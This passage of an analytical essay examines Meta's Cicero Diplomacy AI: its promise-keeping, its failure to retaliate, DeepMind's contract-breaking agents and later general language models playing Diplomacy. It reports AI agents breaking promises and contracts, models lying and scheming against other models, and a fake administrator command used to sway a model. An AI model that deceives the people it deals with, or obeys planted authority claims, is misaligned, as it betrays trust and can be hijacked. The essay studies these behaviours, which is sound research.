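Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous", which is far from "an expert liar". The counts support May on promises about specific moves. But the program that produced them could only compare a stated move with the orders that followed, and it checked no further back than the previous message. It could not detect a broken alliance or a deception built up over a long conversation, whether by Cicero or by a person. These gaps matter especially for Cicero because its planner worked out only the current turn. The low rate is good evidence that Cicero usually made the moves it had just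 promised, but weak evidence that an ally could rely on it for longer.

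## Retaliation, and what Cicero showed about AI progress

Mowshowitz used the name "Hard Problem of Diplomacy" for the question of how a player should respond to a stab, an attack that breaks a promise. The problem also includes how the response people expect affects whether they stab. He thought Cicero had not addressed it. Some players shrug off a stab, while others spend the rest of the game making sure the attacker loses, so a sensible player considers which kind the victim is before attacking. If the victim will bargain with whoever has just become stronger, any tactical opening is worth taking.

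### Living off other people's grudges

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stab would gain the attacker 4 percentage points of score and retaliation would take away 10. If victims retaliate half the time, the attacker can expect to lose 5 points to retaliation, so the stab isn't worth it. But retaliation can't undo a stab, and it ties up units that the victim could use to take centers. A victim who follows causal decision theory, and so chooses whatever has the best consequences from now on, usually won't retaliate. Once other players know this about someone, they can expect to lose little or nothing by stabbing them.

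Anonymity hides Cicero's failure to retaliate. Someone who knew that one of their six rivals never retaliates, but not which one, would expect to lose 5/6 of 5 points, or about 4.2, by stabbing a rival, which is still enough to deter them. Players in the league didn't even know that one of their rivals was like this. Cicero was therefore protected by other players' willingness to retaliate without using its own units for revenge, which is why Mowshowitz called the bots free riders. This protection weakens as the number of bots grows. With four among the six rivals, the expected loss falls to 1.7 points, and stabbing an unidentified player becomes worthwhile even though that player might be human.

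Mowshowitz thought the ideal strategy in a one-off anonymous game is to convince everyone that you will retaliate strongly, then mostly not do it. This is hard for people, and it would be hard for a bot once players knew how bots behaved. He therefore saw human vengefulness as an advantage wherever players have some idea who they are facing. Older programs, such as the computer opponents in the strategy game Civilization, had extreme retaliation written into their rules, which solved the problem but could have serious drawbacks. He wondered how self-driving cars would manage, presumably because drivers will cut in front of a car that always gives way.

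Cicero's planner treats each turn as a separate game. Retaliating this spring might discourage an attack next year, but the planner cannot count that benefit. Only its pull towards human habits favors retaliation, and that pull is just strong enough to decide close choices. Cicero had even less basis for its threats, because its plans covered only the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Cicero might use dialogue more strategically if it modeled relationships over a whole game.

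Zijlstra took advantage of this in the video. By Mowshowitz's account, from about spring 1904 he stopped playing as if against people and took tactical gains without worrying much about revenge. The bots sometimes threatened to throw their centers to another player, but they mostly didn't follow through. Mowshowitz noticed only one later lapse, when Zijlstra worried about annoying Austria. The change explains only part of his recovery, because Italy had also stabbed Austria just when he needed it, and he guessed right at a critical moment.

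### The developers' reply

A co-author of the Cicero paper, who had earlier worked on poker programs, replied on LessWrong that the team had designed Cicero for anonymous games with players drawn from a large pool, not for one person against six known bots. People in such games can reasonably assume that anyone might retaliate, so Cicero benefits from a tit-for-tat reputation without having to earn it.

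The planner relies on the same assumption. It assumes that everyone expects λ, the weight on human habits, to vary from player to player, though Cicero itself always uses a low value. The co-author wrote that if everyone knew which player was the bot, the developers could set the planner to assume that opponents know Cicero's real λ. Cicero would then vary its moves much more and be harder to exploit.

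This is a good answer to the complaint that Cicero plays the natural-looking move too often, but a weaker one on retaliation, because a player can be unpredictable within a turn and still forgive every stab. The co-author and Mowshowitz largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether depending on anonymity is a flaw or a reasonable choice for the league. Another reader doubted that a more vindictive Cicero would have scored higher. That seems right for that league, since revenge had a downside and Cicero's reputation didn't carry over to the next game.

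At top tournaments, by contrast, most elite players avoid lying because their reputations last from one event to the next, according to Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation. Cicero would also have had a reputation if it had played in those tournaments.

The 24 games with announced bots provide some evidence of how people treat an opponent they expect to forgive them. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7 percent of people's messages were deliberate lies to Cicero (273 of 7,395) and 0.6 percent were lies to other people (45). They link the difference to a belief that Cicero does not hold grudges. But both figures are shares of all the messages people sent, and people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another. About 5.3 percent of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2.0 percent of their messages to people, a ratio of less than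 three to one rather than the six to one that the published figures suggest. Some players may also have felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

Cicero still won 20 of the games. One reason may be that its planner never simply assumes a message is honest. In the truce example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England can also reply that it will leave the English Channel if Cicero, as France, moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planner finds that this would leave Cicero too exposed, so Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps those units on the coast. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6 percent of their attempts, well below their success rate with one another, which suggests that a forgiving player can still be hard to fool. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted lies and broken commitments but did not measure how Cicero responded to a stab, so their games provide little evidence about whether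 it lost centers by forgiving.

### Programs that punish

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a direct test of punishment two weeks after Meta announced Cicero. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), the players were programs that agreed on contracts instead of talking in English. A contract limits the orders each side may give. For example, it might forbid Red to move from Ruhr to Burgundy and require it to move from Piedmont to Marseilles.

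To find a good contract, the programs simulated how the next turn might go under different deals. They used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two players' expected results with the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their results without one. A deal that leaves either side with almost no gain makes the product small, so the rule favors contracts that help both. Programs that negotiated this way and always kept their contracts clearly beat programs that could not communicate.

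The researchers then added agents that cheated. "Simple Deviators" agreed to a contract and then moved as if they had never made it. "Conditional Deviators" chose their best move assuming the other side would keep its word. Both beat the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviators did so overwhelmingly.

Bachrach and Kramár describe two defenses. One type of agent stopped negotiating with anyone who broke a contract with it. "Sanctioning Agents" went further and changed their own goals to lower the cheater's expected result. Both defenses reduced the advantage of cheating, and sanctions reduced it more. The team then trained a contract-breaking agent over many games against Sanctioning Agents. It learned to break a contract only when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little in return, mostly late in the game. It kept more than 99.7 percent of its contracts and finished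 only slightly ahead of the Sanctioning Agents.

These experiments support Mowshowitz's view that a reliable threat of retaliation protects a player. They don't show why a player who wants only to win would carry out the threat, because the researchers built the grudge into the agent, much as the designers of Civilization had. Bachrach and Kramár point out that agents may have reason to stop punishing when it hurts their own position, and that cooperation can then decline. They suggest repeated games or a reputation system as possible remedies, neither of which the anonymous league had.

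### Engineering or scale

Mowshowitz also asked what Cicero implied about AI in general. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had answered that question three days after the announcement in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. They were impressed, but called Cicero "hardly a poster child" for the idea that progress comes from making models bigger. Its developers had divided it into specialized modules by hand and prepared much of the training data themselves. Experts had judged thousands of messages from an early version. The developers used one artificial dataset to train Cicero not to miscount the units on the board and another to improve its handling of negation.

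Marcus and Davis doubted that such a system could do much else. AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, learns entirely by playing itself, so DeepMind could retrain it for a larger Go board with little extra work. To adapt Cicero to a map of Europe in 1400, Meta might have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games on that map.

Gwern defended the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI improves mainly through larger models, more data and more computing power. In June 2020, Gwern wrote that Diplomacy with conversation could not be much harder than the silent game, while researchers in the field had forecast in 2019 that the version with conversation would take until 2029. Cicero's language model would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier, and Gwern expected later versions to need fewer of the hand-made parts. As evidence, Gwern said the filters removed only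 15.5 percent of messages. That figure understates the filtering, since the nonsense filters alone discarded 53 percent of drafts in the tournament games.

The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Gwern complained that someone can always add a hand-made part to a large model and then give that part the credit. A safety researcher replied that both theories could explain Cicero after the fact.

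Mowshowitz sided more with Marcus, because he thought how Meta had built Cicero was more informative than who had predicted the date. He thought Cicero's tactics were weak, and attributed this to Meta not caring enough, or not having the skill, to build a better engine. He also suspected that earlier teams had struggled with no-press Diplomacy because they were not trying very hard and were unwilling to use a lot of "kludges". His judgment of Meta assumes that Cicero's tactics were weak, but the program's results against people give good reason to doubt this.

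Some readers asked whether an advantage in speed or attention counts as progress. One compared Cicero to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the fast-moving computer game StarCraft II, which could control its units more precisely than a person can with a mouse. Another answered that machines have such advantages outside games too. A system that can hold six conversations at once could, with enough computing power, hold millions.

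### General models play Diplomacy

In November 2022, one LessWrong reader predicted that someone would replace Cicero's collection of parts with a more general model within a year or two. It took a little longer. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), ordinary language models played full-press Diplomacy without special training. The study's software described the board in text, listed every legal move, and gave each model a private diary and a record of its relations with the other powers.

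In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and the games ran until 1925 at the latest. A model's score was the years it survived, plus its supply centers, plus the years remaining if it won outright. Years were apparently counted from 1900, so a model that reached 1925 with ten centers would score 35. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, while the small models Mistral-Small and Gemma-3-12b scored 31.1 and 29.4. Larger models generally did better, although Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters beat a Qwen3 model with 235 billion.

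Prompts also made a large difference. By default, the models often ordered their units to stay put. When the researchers forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine of ten games as France, up from three. People still had to do some engineering, but it was mostly rewriting instructions and reorganizing information, which is far less work than building Cicero.

This favors Gwern's expectation that general models would make many of the special parts unnecessary. It doesn't show that general models play as well as Cicero did, because Duffy and colleagues didn't test them against people or Cicero. The game engine also rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. Mowshowitz was right that Cicero relied heavily on hand design, but this reliance turned out to be a poor guide to what later systems would need.

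The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against the orders that followed. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2 percent on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent, with wide differences between kinds of promise:

| Promise broken | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
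| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Defense | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Joint attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals and suggest that the models break the promises that would limit them most. Incompetence could also explain much of the pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires a correct order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The figures also can't be compared with Cicero's rate of 0.76 percent, which was a share of all messages, not of promises.

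A separate experiment put one model in charge of Turkey when every other power regarded it as an enemy. The researchers told the model to improve relations using a given method, and ran each method 20 times with each of three models playing Turkey. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Reasoning and appeals to empathy or fairness had little success. Sincere apologies and lies worked markedly better, with lies succeeding in 11 percent of attempts. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey succeeded in 31 percent.

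Success meant only that a power stopped rating Turkey as "Enemy", even if its moves didn't change. Other models may also be harder to sway than Mistral-Small. Still, a player that drops a grudge after an apology is a tempting target for a stab, so these general models may have the same weakness that Mowshowitz saw in Cicero.

Alex Duffy, who built the system, wrote in the online publication Every that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often stubbornly chose peace over victory. Models behave deceptively in other games too. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on 15 models in a two-player war game with free messages, in which each side sees only part of the board. Of the messages that losing models sent near the end, 28 percent contained threats the models could not carry out, rather like the Cicero bots' threats to throw their centers. The models announced building a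 silo only 14 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for building tanks. They may have been hiding the silos, or they may just have forgotten to mention them.

### Meta's choice of game

Mowshowitz agreed with Gwern that the main news was that Meta had bothered to build a Diplomacy AI. Gwern reasoned that Diplomacy is a niche game that nobody needed to solve by any particular date, so the timing depended mostly on who chose to pay for the work. Mowshowitz added that people should now see Meta as even more of a "bad actor". Diplomacy rewards manipulation, and he remarked that anyone who wanted a scary-sounding game would pick it.

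Readers disagreed about this. One was less troubled by Cicero's abilities than by how Meta had presented them, using words like "cooperation" to play down the deception. Another thought the deception was too limited to matter. This reader argued that Cicero's skill would not carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy, and that its broken promises were like those of a computer opponent in Civilization that attacks despite a peace treaty. Meta's staff mostly did not expect human-level AI soon, so they had no reason to see the project as dangerous. A third reader pointed out that the parts of Cicero that explained its plans fairly honestly could be useful in a system with a better goal than winning.

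The argument about narrowness is convincing for Cicero, and Marcus and Davis's account of how hard Cicero would be to retrain supports it. The argument doesn't extend to general models, which lie and bluff in games without special training and have many other uses. But this makes Meta's decision look less important, since later models didn't need anyone to build a Diplomacy AI first to acquire these abilities.

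The complaint about presentation is partly fair. Meta introduced Diplomacy to the public as a game that "requires building trust, negotiating and cooperating with multiple players", which is true but leaves out the betrayals. Bakhtin and colleagues were more open in the scientific paper, where they wrote that dishonesty is commonplace in Diplomacy and that the game encourages players to trust no one. They also discussed how others might misuse the technology.
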